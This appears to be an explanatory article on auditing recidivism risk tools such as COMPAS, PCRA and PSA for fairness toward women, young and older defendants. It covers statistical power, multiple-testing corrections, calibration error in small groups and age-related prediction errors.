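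The vendor's outline, though, counts against the idea that COMPAS has to lower its scores for teenagers. It gives age a negative weight, so each additional year reduces the score. Such a formula gives an 18-year-old more points for age than a 20-year-old, whatever combinations of factors it leaves out.

The wide interval above 70 is also weak evidence that the vendor simplified the scoring there. The outcome curve would have a much wider interval than the score curve however the vendor had designed the tool, because a score is a direct output of the formula, while a yes-or-no outcome gives little information about a person's underlying risk. Suppose the mimic model is typically off by 2 points for each of 35 people. The standard error of their average score is then 2/√35, or 0.34 points. In ProPublica's file, 31% of people with low scores and 61% of people with higher scores reoffended, which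 is roughly 0.25 units of log-odds per point, so the standard error is about 0.09 units. If 11% of the same 35 people reoffend, the standard error for their outcomes is 0.54 units, about six times as large.

### Do missing features matter more than sample size?

Tan and colleagues tested for missing features by comparing the two models' errors. If COMPAS uses something that isn't in the file and helps to predict reoffending, both models should make larger errors for the people it affects, so the sizes of their errors should be positively correlated. For COMPAS, the 95% interval for the correlation was 0.10 to 0.13. For the other three tools, the intervals included zero or came very close to it.

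The correlation is small, and missing features aren't the only possible cause. An outcome model makes larger errors on average for people near 50% risk than for people near 10%. A mimic model may also make larger errors in the middle of the 1-to-10 scale, because scores there can be wrong in either direction. The two models' errors could therefore be correlated even if no features were missing.

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) provide more direct evidence that the file is incomplete. In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, they used the vendor's documentation to list the questionnaire items behind each score. Public records supplied only 4 of the general score's 26 items. All 12 items on work and education and all 10 on substance abuse were missing. For the violence score, they could reconstruct 11 of 26 items. Both scores use far fewer items than the 137 questions that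 people often cite as inputs to COMPAS. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* explains that most of the 137 concern a person's needs and play no part in the risk score.

Tan and colleagues also varied the number of people used to train the mimic model. Its typical error (the square root of the average squared error) was about 2.0 points on the 1-to-10 scale. Guessing the average for everyone would give an error of 2.9 if scores were spread evenly over the scale.

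| Training data for the mimic model | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Only 1,000 people | 2.1 |
| The usual training data | 2.0 |
| The usual data plus 3,000 people with scores but no outcomes | 1.98 |

More flexible models didn't help either. A random forest had an error of 2.02, close to the 2.11 of a simple linear model. Tan and colleagues concluded that missing features were a more pressing problem than sample size. This is convincing for the average person's score, because a computer program produces the scores, and a flexible model with all the inputs and thousands of examples should reproduce them much more closely.

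But the conclusion doesn't extend to the smallest groups, because they barely affect an average over everyone. Suppose the error for people over 70 doubled from 2 to 4 points. They are 0.5% of the file, so the average squared error would rise from 4.00 to 4.06 and the typical error from 2.00 to 2.015. The reported margin on the typical error is about 0.045, three times the change. The test is more informative about women. If their error rose from 2 to 2.5 points, the overall figure would reach 2.10, about the level Tan and colleagues saw with only 1,000 people.

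The test also concerns only the mimic model. A fixed formula can be learned from few examples of its outputs, as the result with 1,000 people suggests, but estimating how often a group reoffends takes many more because each person contributes a single yes or no. The 3,000 additional people had no recorded outcomes, so they couldn't improve the outcome model, whose curve is the uncertain one above 70.

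### Reconstructing the age curve from the lowest scores

Rudin and colleagues object to using a mimic model to find out how COMPAS treats age. If age is related to questionnaire answers that the auditor doesn't have, the model will attribute the effect of those answers to age. Roughly,

mimic curve at a given age = COMPAS's own age term + average contribution of the missing answers at that age.

In an invented example, COMPAS gives teenagers 1 point more than 30-year-olds for their age but 1.5 points less for substance abuse, because they report fewer drug problems. The mimic curve would put teenagers half a point below 30-year-olds, even though the formula adds a point for being young.

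Rudin and colleagues therefore looked at the lowest scores at each age instead of the average. They used the raw scores, which COMPAS later converts to the 1-to-10 scale. Their argument runs as follows:

- The score is a sum of separate terms for age, age at first arrest and each questionnaire scale.
- Only the two age terms can lower the score. The scales add either nothing or something positive.
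- At most ages, the file includes at least one person whose first arrest was at their current age and who gets nothing from any of the scales.
- That person has the lowest possible score for their age, so the lower edge of the scores traces the age term.

They first drew a rough curve along the lower edge and removed fewer than ten people whose scores fell clearly below it, on the grounds that their recorded ages were probably wrong. They then fitted connected straight lines to people with no known contribution from any scale: 100 people for the general score and 92 for the violence score. The fitted lines give these values:

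| Age when scored | General score (raw) | Violence score (raw) |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | −1.2 | −1.9 |
| 20 | −1.3 | −2.3 |
| 30 | −1.9 | −3.2 |
| 50 | −2.6 | −4.2 |
| 70 | −3.0 | −4.7 |

Both scores keep falling as people get older, so the youngest get the most points for age. The violence score falls especially fast until about age 22.

The lowest of many scores tends to be lower than the lowest of a few, so the shape of the edge might only reflect how many people there are at each age. To check this, Rudin and colleagues took at most 150 people of each age and got nearly the same lines. They also found that at many ages several people on the edge had exactly the same score, as one would expect if age alone contributed to the score.

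That doesn't rule out an error at the youngest ages. Rudin and colleagues couldn't check the assumption about zero contributions for work, education or substance abuse, because they didn't have defendants' answers to those questions. If hardly any 18-year-olds have the steady job that earns zero points, even the lowest scores at 18 include some points for employment. The edge would then be too high at 18 and fall too steeply afterwards, and several 18-year-olds could still share the same score.

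The reconstruction also can't show whether the vendor treats people over 70 differently. It uses a single straight line for everyone from about 50 upwards, and people in their fifties and sixties largely determine the slope.

The vendor's reply supports part of the reconstruction. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, a rejoinder by Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), quotes Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza of Northpointe, who called the formula in the practitioners' guide "clearly informal" and said that variable transformations were beyond the guide's scope. Rudin and colleagues take this to mean that COMPAS may transform age before weighting it, as their bent line implies. Jackson and Mendoza didn't publish the transformation.

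They also criticised a test meant to show that the fitted line captured all of the effect of age on COMPAS scores. Rudin and colleagues had subtracted the line from the scores and found that adding current age hardly improved a model of the remainder. But the model always included age at first arrest, which is related to current age and could have stood in for it. Rudin and colleagues replied that they had looked for an effect of age at first arrest and found none.

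Another analysis also found the highest average scores among the youngest defendants. According to Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the "black box"* (2018), the law professors Megan Stevenson and Christopher Slobogin attributed roughly 60% of the COMPAS violence score to age and found that average scores drop sharply between 18 and 30. Rudin and colleagues raise the same objection about missing answers to this work. The objection applies to the 60% figure but not to the average scores at each age, which can be calculated without knowing how the scores were produced.

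### Who were the 18- and 19-year-olds?

Tan and colleagues report low scores at 18 and 19, while Rudin and colleagues find that age adds the most to a COMPAS score at 18. The two results may mostly concern different people.

Barenstein confirms that the file's age column gives people's ages in early April 2016, whereas Rudin and colleagues calculated age on the day of the score. If Tan and colleagues used the column as published, their 18- and 19-year-olds were 18 at most when the county scored them. Almost everyone who was 18 or 19 when scored would then appear in the age range where the mimic and outcome curves match.

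The error in the follow-up period makes the comparison worse. Someone listed as 19 or younger in April 2016 was at most 17 two years before. Any of them who were adults when scored must therefore have been scored after 1 April 2014, which puts them among the 998 people kept in the data only because they had reoffended. The outcome model was therefore bound to estimate a very high risk for them.

There can't be many adults with a recorded age of 18 or 19. If the county scored young adults at a steady rate and a third to a half of them were rearrested, there would be about 20 to 30 such adults among the roughly 200 people listed as 18 to 20. Everyone else recorded as 18 or 19 would be a minor.

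Young defendants' high risk is probably real despite ProPublica's error. Rudin and colleagues, who required two years of follow-up for everyone, also found that the chance of a new charge falls with age. The error affects the height of the outcome curve at the youngest ages, where Tan and colleagues compared it with the scores.

Keeping only reoffenders should raise the average score, so it doesn't explain the low mimic curve. In Barenstein's tables, 62% of the 998 additional reoffenders had medium or high scores, compared with 32% of people who didn't reoffend. The curve may be low by chance, since with 25 people and a typical error of 2 points, the average score has a standard error of 0.4 points. Minors may also have answered the questionnaire differently from adults. The reconstructed age term for the general score falls by only 0.11 raw points between ages 18 and 20, while models of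 what was left after subtracting that term were typically off by more than 0.5. Modest differences in the missing answers could easily outweigh the effect of age.

The two results could both be right, even for the same people, because they measure different things. The reconstruction estimates how many points the formula gives for youth alone. The mimic curve describes the scores that young people get, given the features in the file, which is more useful for checking whether the scores match the outcomes. Like the mimic model, the outcome model lacks the questionnaire answers, so both age curves absorb the effects of those answers. If COMPAS weighted the answers exactly in line with their relationship to reoffending, these distortions would cancel when one curve was subtracted from the other. The objection by Rudin and colleagues is therefore stronger against claims about COMPAS's formula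 than against the comparison with outcomes.

### What data would settle it?

Anyone can do part of the work with the public records. An auditor would recalculate age as of the day of the score, remove everyone scored after 1 April 2014, and fit both models again. For the mimic model, the auditor could also include the people ProPublica dropped. By Barenstein's count, 3,117 people with scores are missing from the two-year file, and nearly all of them had no new arrest. They are probably the 3,000 people Tan and colleagues added in their experiment, for which they reported only the overall error. A new mimic curve for ages 18 and 19, with these people included and ages corrected, would show whether the low scores persist.

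An auditor would need the formula or the missing questionnaire answers to find out how COMPAS itself uses age. Rudin and colleagues quote Jackson and Mendoza as saying that every agency using the tools already has full access to the risk variables and scoring logic. If so, Broward County could settle the dispute over the age term by scoring invented defendants who differ only in age.

None of this would tell us much more about the over-70s' actual risk. Correcting ProPublica's error would leave even fewer of them in the file. If 4 of the 35 reoffended, about one of those four would be in the file only because of the error. The formula would show exactly how COMPAS scores people over 70, but their actual risk would be as uncertain as before. Narrowing the interval around their reoffending rate would require data on more people over 70, each followed for two full years.

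## How many people does an audit need to detect unequal treatment?

The number of additional people over 70 an auditor needs depends on the size of the gap they want to find. If a tool wrongly rated two thirds of older people high risk, a few dozen records would be enough to show it. Finding a gap of 5 percentage points would take about 900 people over 70.

### Power and the smallest detectable gap

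Auditors usually compare two groups with a significance test. A gap is significant at the 5% level if chance would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time when the tool treats both groups alike. Power is the chance that the test detects a gap of a given size if it exists. Researchers conventionally aim for 80% power.

When both groups have rates near *p*, the smallest gap a test will detect with 80% power is roughly

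smallest detectable gap = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)).

The square root is the standard error of the difference between the two rates. An observed gap must be at least 1.96 standard errors to count as significant. If the true gap were exactly that size, about half of all samples would show a smaller one by chance. A true gap 0.84 standard errors larger raises the share of samples with a significant result to 80%.

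The counts *n*₁ and *n*₂ include only the people the measure covers, which for a false positive rate means those who did not reoffend. The table applies the formula to a Broward file of 6,900 people, using a false positive rate of 30%. It compares women with men, and each age group with everyone else. It assumes that 47% of men and 45% of the people outside each age group reoffended.

| Group | People | Assumed reoffending rate | Did not reoffend | Smallest detectable gap |
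|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 1,300 | 36% | 832 | 5 points |
| Aged 18 to 20 | 200 | 50% | 100 | 13 points |
| Over 70 | 35 | 11% | 31 | 23 points |

The rate for the youngest group is a guess, but the result doesn't depend on it much. If it were 60%, the smallest detectable gap would be between 14 and 15 points. The size of the comparison group matters even less. With an unlimited number of younger defendants, the smallest detectable gap for the over-70s would still be 23 points.

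Other measures are calculated from different groups of people. The false negative rate, for example, includes only reoffenders, and at the assumed 11% reoffending rate there would be about four of them among the over-70s. At the same 30% rate, the smallest detectable gap would be more than 60 percentage points.

### What "no significant difference" means

For women, a result of no significant difference in false positive rates is informative because an auditor can also rule out a large gap. Downey calculated almost equal rates for women and men, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 4 percentage points lower for women to 3 points higher.

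A finding of "no significant difference" means almost nothing for the over-70s. Suppose the false positive rate for younger people is known to be 30%. If the tool treated older people the same way, about 9 of the 31 over-70s who did not reoffend would have a medium or high score. An exact test would give a significant result only if the number were 4 or fewer, or 15 or more, so any observed rate from 16% to 45% would be reported as "no significant difference". If the true rate for the over-70s were 20% or 40%, the test would miss the difference more than three times out of four.

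Low power also exaggerates the gaps that an auditor does find. If the true rate for the over-70s were 20%, the result would be significant only in samples where the recorded rate happened to be 13% or lower. The auditor would then report a gap of at least 17 points when the real one was 10.

Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) write in *KAISEN* that an audit may find no disparity because none exists, because the auditor tested the wrong features, or because the group was too small for the audit to detect one, and that the result looks the same in each case. Using synthetic medical data, they compared patient groups on 15 characteristics and counted how often each characteristic produced a statistically significant gap. This count had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the size of the gap. The correlation rose to 0.78 when they divided each gap by the smallest one the test could detect, so significance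 partly reflected the number of patients in the smaller group.

### Planning for groups of unequal size

An auditor who is still collecting data can turn the formula around and solve for the number of people. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a version for groups of unequal size:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*v*₁/*w* + *v*₂/(1 − *w*)) / (gap − tolerance)².

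Here *n* is the total number of people, *w* is the share of them in the first group, and *v*₁ and *v*₂ measure how variable each group's result is. For a false positive rate *f* in a group where a share *r* reoffends, *v* = *f*(1 − *f*)/(1 − *r*). Dividing by 1 − *r* accounts for the fact that the false positive rate includes only people who did not reoffend.

Under the same assumptions as before, an auditor would need about 37,000 people to detect a 10-point gap between the over-70s and everyone else, if the sample had the same mix of ages as the Broward file. Only about 190 of them would be over 70, and almost all the other records would add nothing useful.

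The total is smallest when each group's share of the sample is proportional to √*v*, so the group with the more variable result gets more people. That gives about 960 people, 420 of them over 70. An auditor who already has thousands of records on younger people needs only about 190 people over 70, because the younger group then adds hardly any uncertainty.

The tolerance is the largest gap the auditor is willing to accept. Setting it above zero makes unequal treatment harder to detect. If the true gap is 10 points and the tolerance is 5, the sample must be four times as large as with no tolerance, because only the 5 points above the tolerance count as evidence.

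The number of people an audit needs also depends on the measure. In an example that predicts income from American census data, Singh and colleagues needed about 1.6 times as many people to compare true positive rates (the share of high earners whom the model identified) as to compare the share of each group predicted to have a high income. The second measure uses everyone in each group and doesn't require the auditor to know the outcomes.

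### Testing many groups

These calculations assume a single comparison, but auditors often test many groups. If a tool treated 48 groups identically, tests at the 5% level would produce 2.4 false alarms on average. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 91%.

The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 48 tests, each gap has to be significant at about the 0.1% level, which raises the 1.96 in the formula to 3.28. The smallest detectable gaps grow to about 7 points for women, 19 for people aged 18 to 20 and 34 for the over-70s. Testing more groups therefore makes it harder to find a disparity in any one of them, and tests on the small groups already had little power.

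*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) separates two tasks that need different corrections: flagging a group, which means concluding that its disparity is larger than a tolerance, and certifying a group, which means concluding that its disparity is within acceptable limits. An auditor who flags assumes that the tool treats the group acceptably unless there is enough evidence otherwise, while an auditor who certifies starts from the opposite assumption.

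An audit can therefore end without flagging or certifying a group, and usually does when the group is small. If the recorded false positive rate for the over-70s exactly matched everyone else's, the 95% interval for the difference would still extend 16 percentage points in each direction. An auditor couldn't flag the group, and could certify only that the gap was under 16 points.

Cherian and Candès consider a false certificate more harmful than a false flag, so they set a stricter standard for certificates: the chance that even one of them is wrong must stay below a limit such as 5% or 10%. For flags, they limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flags that are wrong. They use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which works as follows for 48 groups and a limit of 10%:

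- Calculate a p-value for each group, meaning the chance of a gap at least as large as the recorded one if the true gap were no larger than the tolerance.
- Rank the groups from the smallest p-value to the largest.
- Find the last group whose p-value is no more than its rank times 0.10/48, and flag that group and every group ranked above it.

The top-ranked group needs a p-value of 0.002 or less to be flagged on its own, but the tenth-ranked group needs only 0.021 or less. So a small group with moderate evidence is easier to flag when many other groups have strong evidence. The limit applies to the list of flags as a whole and gives no guarantee about any particular group on it.

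To certify groups, Cherian and Candès resample the records many times and note the largest deviation across all groups each time. Very small groups would dominate that maximum and make the limits useless for every group, so the method scales the deviations by group size. Below a size that the user chooses, the scaling no longer fully compensates for small size. With the 1% threshold in their examples, a group making up 0.5% of the records gets an interval about 2.8 times as wide as its size alone would require.

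The simulations also show that the guarantees weaken in small samples. With 100 records, limits that should have held for all groups 90% of the time held 84% of the time. In one test, the method certified 4% of the qualifying regions with 100 records and 57% with 1,600.

### An audit of 48 groups in the COMPAS data

Cherian and Candès used the flagging method on 6,781 people from ProPublica's data, in 48 overlapping groups defined by race, sex and age. They first looked for groups with a false positive rate at least 5 percentage points above the average, limiting the expected share of flags that were false to 10%. The method flagged nearly every group of people under 25.

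ProPublica's follow-up error didn't cause this finding, because it added only reoffenders to the file and so didn't change the false positive rates. The finding also doesn't show that the formula overestimates young people's risk. A group with a higher reoffending rate usually has more people above the cutoff, including some who don't go on to reoffend, so even a perfectly calibrated tool would tend to give it a higher false positive rate. The flags are therefore compatible with Tan and colleagues' finding that scores were too low for 18- and 19-year-olds.

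Cherian and Candès then looked for groups whose positive predictive value was at least 5 points below the average. They could flag only three: women, women under 25, and white women under 25. Each group contains the next, so the flags are partly based on the same people. The result for women agrees with Downey's gap of 13 points between the sexes, and it remains after a correction for testing dozens of groups.

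The absence of flags is much weaker evidence. If 42% of the 549 Black women in the smaller file had medium or high scores, the same share as among all women, their predictive value would be calculated from about 230 people. Even without correcting for multiple tests, the method would have an 80% chance of flagging them only if their predictive value were about 13 points below average. It could easily miss a shortfall of 8 or 9 points.

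The over-70s aren't a separate group in this audit. The total of 48 fits the three age bands in ProPublica's file, the oldest of which is "over 45". A disparity confined to 35 people would be hard to detect among the about 1,300 in that band.

Larger groups can provide enough data for a certificate. Among 2,525 Black and white defendants with scores of 5 or more, Cherian and Candès certified that the share who reoffended was at least 1.87 percentage points higher for Black defendants. On this measure, the certificate supports Northpointe's argument that its scores were no less predictive for Black defendants.

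### Why calibration looks worse in small groups

Significance tests account for group size, but some common summary measures, such as the expected calibration error, don't. To calculate this error, an auditor sorts people into bins by predicted risk and averages the absolute difference between the predicted and observed rates across the bins.

The measure uses absolute errors, so chance deviations can't cancel out. If the predicted and true risks are both 40%, the observed rate in a bin of 20 people may still be 30% or 50%, and either counts as an error of 10 points. The table shows the average error that chance alone would produce in a perfectly calibrated model with ten equal bins, assuming for simplicity that the risk is 40% in each.

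| Group | People | People per bin | Apparent calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 5,600 | 560 | 2 points |
| Women | 1,300 | 130 | 3 points |
| Aged 18 to 20 | 200 | 20 | 9 points |
| Over 70 | 35 | 3 or 4 | 22 points |

If the over-70s had a risk of 11%, which is more realistic, their apparent error would still be about 15 points. An auditor who compared these figures directly would conclude that the model was badly calibrated for the oldest and youngest defendants, even though it was equally good for everyone.

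Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023), in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, demonstrate this bias with simulated data and recommend a corrected measure. The correction relies on the fact that, in a bin of *m* people with true risk *p*,

expected squared difference = (true difference)² + *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*.

The last term is the contribution of chance. The auditor can estimate it from the data and subtract it before averaging over the bins and taking the square root. Petersen and colleagues combine this correction with a rule that uses as many bins as possible, provided that the observed rate rises from each bin to the next and each bin has at least 10 people. In their simulations, the combination was less biased and varied less than the alternatives they tried.

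For the 35 over-70s, this rule would allow at most three bins. The correction stops small groups from looking worse on average, but their results remain very uncertain. The AUC has no comparable bias towards worse values in small groups, but it is also uncertain when there are few people.

### A Catalan study with 41 groups

Petersen and colleagues tried their approach on records of 4,652 young people in Catalonia who had taken part in an educational programme after a conviction. They trained a model to predict reoffending within five years, using features such as age, sex, area of origin, criminal record and type of offence. About 34% of the young people reoffended.

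They set aside 20% of the records, or about 930 people, for testing. They examined every group they could form from sex, age at the time of the crime, area of origin and province with at least 100 people in the test set, which gave 41 overlapping groups. To measure uncertainty, they resampled each group's test records 200 times and recalculated the AUC and calibration error each time.

The model did reasonably well overall, with an AUC above 0.7. But the results for small groups were so uncertain that Petersen and colleagues called reliable statements about fairness "near-impossible".

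A rough calculation shows why 100 people weren't enough. If 34 of them reoffended and the AUC was 0.70, its 95% interval would run from about 0.59 to 0.81. Petersen and colleagues also studied a depression model with data on more than 400,000 people, testing only groups of at least 2,000. AUCs ranged from 0.60 to 0.75, and they could conclude that the model clearly served some groups better than others. With 100 people per group, the 95% interval around a single AUC would have been wider than that whole range.

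The Catalan study also shows that building and testing a model on the same dataset leaves fewer people for the test. An auditor who fitted an outcome model to the Broward file and held back 20% of the records would have about seven people over 70 to test it on. An auditor who only wants to check the COMPAS scores against outcomes can use all 35, because there is no model to train.

### Groups too small for any significant result

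Some groups are too small for a significance test to detect a disadvantage, even if every member gets an unfavourable prediction. Suppose a model gives 90% of people an unfavourable prediction. If it treats a group of *n* people like everyone else, the chance that all of them get an unfavourable prediction is 0.9ⁿ. A two-sided test at the 5% level allows 2.5% in each direction, so the group needs about 35 people before even this result would be significant.

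*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) shows how this "no-power" zone changes with the overall rate of unfavourable predictions. Its figure for a rate of 90% is also 35 people. When the rate is 50%, a group of 10 can produce a significant result only if at least 9 of its members get an unfavourable prediction.

An audit of a very small group may be able to detect unusually harsh treatment but not unusually lenient treatment. Of the seven or so women over 70 in the Broward file, perhaps six did not reoffend. If the overall false positive rate of 30% applied to them, there would be a 12% chance that none of the six was rated medium or high, so even that result would not show that the tool was unusually lenient with them. An auditor could show that it was unusually harsh only if it had wrongly rated at least five of the six as medium or high.

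Their test uses the ordinary large-sample formula when each group contains at least 30 people with each prediction. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian estimate, which allows for uncertainty that the ordinary formula misses. In one example from census income data, a group had only two members. The ordinary formula gave a far too narrow interval for their disparity, from −20 to −19 points, while the Bayesian interval ran from −19 to +49.

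Ferrara and colleagues also trained models on ProPublica's file, using 20 random divisions. For one small group, a rule that treats any gap above 10 points as unfair found a violation in about half of the divisions, while the size-adaptive test gave the same result in all 20. This consistency is an advantage over a fixed threshold, but a test with very little power will also be consistent, because it almost never finds a violation. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) therefore treats the smallest detectable disparity as a "resolution limit" that auditors should work out for each group size.

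A test on a group just outside the no-power zone is still unlikely to give a significant result. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), which builds on the size-adaptive test, reports a simulation with a true positive rate of 85% in a large reference group and 70% in several smaller ones. Only people with a positive outcome count towards the true positive rate.

| People with a positive outcome in the smaller group | Share of tests that found the 15-point gap |
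|---|---|
| 5 | 9% |
| 30 | 52% |
| 120 | 95% |

With 5 people, the test detected the gap little more often than the 5% of the time it would be expected to flag one if none existed. With 30, the usual rule of thumb, it had only about an even chance of detecting the gap.

The same study's results on criminal-justice data seem to contradict this pessimism. The study used half of a file of 4,966 Black and white defendants from the COMPAS data to train a neural network, and the other half to test it. On average, 27 of 35 groups defined by race, sex and age had a true positive rate significantly different from everyone else's, even after a correction for multiple tests.

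Most of those groups weren't small, however. The study divides its 2,483 training records by the 35 groups and gets about 71 per group, but the groups overlap. Each person belongs to seven of them: one each for race, sex and age, three for pairs of these features, and one for all three. The average group therefore has about 500 people, half of whom reoffended. The oldest age band is "over 45", so the over-70s are again part of a much larger group. The results also apply to the researchers' own model, not to COMPAS scores.

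### What to print for a group that an audit can barely measure

An auditor who leaves small groups out of the results hides the fact that nobody has checked them. Reporting a percentage without an interval is hardly better, because readers will compare it with the percentages for larger groups. Petersen and colleagues recommend reporting an interval for each group, so that people who know the field can decide which differences matter. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends also reporting the number of people, the recorded gap and the smallest detectable gap. It advises auditors to describe a group without a significant result as unresolved.

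The table shows how this might look for the false positive rate. The figures for women come from the larger version of ProPublica's file. The six older people with medium or high scores are invented.

| | Women | Over 70 |
|---|---|---|
| People in the file | 1,395 | 35 |
| Did not reoffend | 897 | 31 |
| Of these, rated medium or high | 288 (32%) | 6 (19%) |
| 95% interval for the rate | 29% to 35% | 9% to 36% |
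| Rate in the comparison group | 32% (men) | 32% (everyone else) |
| Smallest detectable gap | 5 points | 23 points |
| Finding | Any gap is probably below 4 points | Unresolved |

The recorded gap for the over-70s is 13 points, far larger than the gap for women, but it is compatible with no difference. Reporting the counts and the interval keeps readers from concluding that COMPAS was lenient with older people, as the two percentages alone might suggest, or that it treated them like everyone else, as "not significant" alone might suggest.

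The auditor should also state how many groups and measures the audit covered, including those with no notable result, because one significant gap means less if it was the most striking of 48 comparisons. It helps to choose the tolerance and the groups before looking at the outcomes. Otherwise, an auditor can move the age cutoff from 70 to 68 or 72 until a gap appears.

When a group is too small for a test of outcomes, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends using evidence about the procedure, such as which features a tool uses and how it combines them. For COMPAS, scoring invented defendants who differ only in age would provide such evidence without requiring more records of real defendants.

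## Do larger samples confirm the errors for women, the young and the old?

The Broward County records can't show whether COMPAS scores are accurate for teenagers or people over 70, and even the clearer result for women comes from one tool in one county. Larger studies of other risk tools can show whether tools that use similar information tend to err in the same direction for these groups, though they can't test COMPAS itself.

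These studies look for differential prediction, which means that the same score goes with different reoffending rates in different groups. The usual test fits a model of this form:

log-odds of reoffending = *a* + *b*·score + *c*·group + *d*·(score × group).

If *d* is zero but *c* is not, the score separates higher-risk from lower-risk people about equally well in both groups, but one group reoffends less often than the other at the same score. An official who reads the score the same way for everyone will overestimate the risk of the group that reoffends less. If *d* is not zero, the gap between the groups widens or narrows as the score rises. Researchers who look mainly at *d* can therefore miss an error that shows up in *c*, which explains much of an apparent disagreement about age.

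### Women and tools that ignore sex

US federal probation officers use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), which doesn't take sex into account, to decide who needs intensive services after a conviction. Skeem, Monahan and Lowenkamp (2016) compared the scores of 14,310 people with their later arrests, and expected to find little bias. According to Palo Alto University's summary of the study, *Gender Equality is an Inequality in Risk Assessment*, the PCRA predicted arrests well for both sexes, and *d* was not significant. But among people rated "moderate" risk, 37% of women and 52% of men reoffended. At a given score, men were 1.53 times as likely as women to be arrested for any crime and 2.27 times as likely to be arrested for a violent one.

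A gap of 15 percentage points in a sample of this size is unlikely to be due to chance. If the men's rate were known precisely, a sample of about 80 women in the moderate band would give an 80% chance of detecting a gap that large.

The error for women is somewhat smaller than the gap between men's and women's reoffending rates, because a probation officer who ignores sex would expect everyone in the band to reoffend at the combined rate. If women were a fifth of the band, that rate would be 49%, 12 points too high for women and 3 points too low for men. Women got slightly lower PCRA scores than men, entirely because they had shorter criminal records, but the difference was too small to reflect how much less often they reoffended.

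The gap is close to the 13 points that Downey found for COMPAS in Broward County. Hamilton's *The Sexist Algorithm* (2019) and Corbett-Davies and Goel's *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) also conclude that COMPAS overstates women's risk, but both use the same Broward data. The PCRA study can count as independent confirmation because it covers a different tool and different people.

The results are similar for a third tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which courts use before trial. It gives each defendant separate scores from 1 to 6 for missing court, a new arrest and a new violent arrest. It doesn't count sex either. *Justice involvement prediction as individuals age* (Silver, DeMichele and colleagues) followed 31,527 defendants in three counties, about 8,800 of them women. Among people with the same score, women's odds of a new arrest were 15% lower than men's, and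 their odds of a new violent arrest were 23% lower, after adjusting for age, race, county, charges and length of follow-up. If a man's risk of a new arrest was 25%, a similar woman's was about 22%.

That gap is much smaller than the PCRA's, perhaps partly because the PSA study followed people only until their cases ended, which took about 200 days on average. Adjusting for charges may also have reduced the difference between the sexes.

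For missing court, women and men with the same score differed little. The 95% interval for women's odds runs from about 9% lower to 4% higher than men's, so at the average rate of 21%, women's risk was at most about 1.5 points lower. With 8,800 women, this is good evidence that the same PSA score for missing court corresponds to nearly the same risk for both sexes. Whether a tool overestimates women's risk therefore depends on the outcome it predicts.

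Evidence that a tool "works for women" often concerns only how well it ranks women by risk. Skeem and colleagues cite a meta-analysis which found that the LSI-R, another widely used tool that ignores sex, predicts about equally well for men and women. They point out that the tool could still overestimate women's risk.

### Older and younger people on the PCRA

Palo Alto University also summarises a study of age by Monahan, Skeem and Lowenkamp (2017). The researchers divided 7,350 people with PCRA scores into three age groups: 25 and under, 26 to 40, and 41 and over. The AUC was at least 0.70 in each group, and the association between score and arrest was similarly strong. But within every risk category, older people had lower arrest rates than younger people, so the scores overestimated risk for the oldest group and underestimated it for the youngest.

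The researchers had expected a modest overestimate for older people but not the underestimate for younger ones. The underestimate is in the same direction as the gap in Tan and colleagues' curves for 18- and 19-year-olds, but the younger group here runs up to age 25, so it can't show whether teenagers differ from people in their early twenties.

The PCRA does count age, so the problem is how much weight age gets. Youth adds at most 2 of the 18 possible points. The tool uses the same three age bands as the study, so a 75-year-old gets the same points for age as a 41-year-old. Criminal history counts for much more, and older people have had longer to accumulate one.

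Monahan and colleagues suggest using more age bands, giving age more weight, or interpreting the scores differently for different ages. They acknowledge that each change would also raise young people's estimated risk, which could lead to harsher treatment.

### A larger study that seems to disagree

Silver and colleagues expected the PSA to make the same errors as the PCRA, with scores too low for the young and too high for the old. But in a sample four times as large, they reported only limited evidence of differential prediction by age. They entered age in single years, from 18 to 68, rather than in wide bands.

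Their conclusion depends mainly on *d*, which was not significant for any of the three outcomes (p-values between 0.08 and 0.11). But the same models show a clear effect in *c*. At a given score, each additional year of age lowered the odds of a new arrest by 1.5%, of a new violent arrest by 1.7% and of missing court by 0.5%. (The article's text gives the first figure as 0.15%, but its odds ratio of 0.985 means 1.5%.)

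A fall of 1.5% a year reduces the odds by about 45% between the ages of 25 and 65. The table shows the estimated risk of a new arrest for people with the same score and otherwise similar cases, starting from a 34-year-old with the sample's average risk.

| Age | Risk of a new arrest |
|---|---|
| 20 | 27% |
| 34 | 23% |
| 60 | 17% |

Monahan and colleagues found the same pattern. The score ranks people about equally well at every age, but a given score means a lower risk for older people. The two studies differ more in what they call differential prediction than in what they found about the scores. Silver and colleagues accept in their discussion that the PSA could overpredict or underpredict at different stages of life.

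The PSA's design makes such an error likely. Its score for new arrests counts youth as a risk factor only up to the early twenties, and its other inputs are pending charges and past record. The average score rises steadily between the ages of 24 and 50, while the actual rate of new arrests falls. People aged 65 to 68 had the highest average violence score of any age, even though violent arrests become rarer with age. The sample included few people of those ages, so their exact rank may be partly due to chance.

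The result for *d* deserves some caution too. Silver and colleagues call the interaction nominal because it changes the effect of each point by only 0.2% per year of age. But over 40 years this adds up: each additional point would raise the odds by about 36% at age 20 and 48% at age 60. They also fitted a straight line to the AUCs for each year of age. For new arrests, the line rises from 0.63 at age 18 to 0.68 at age 68.

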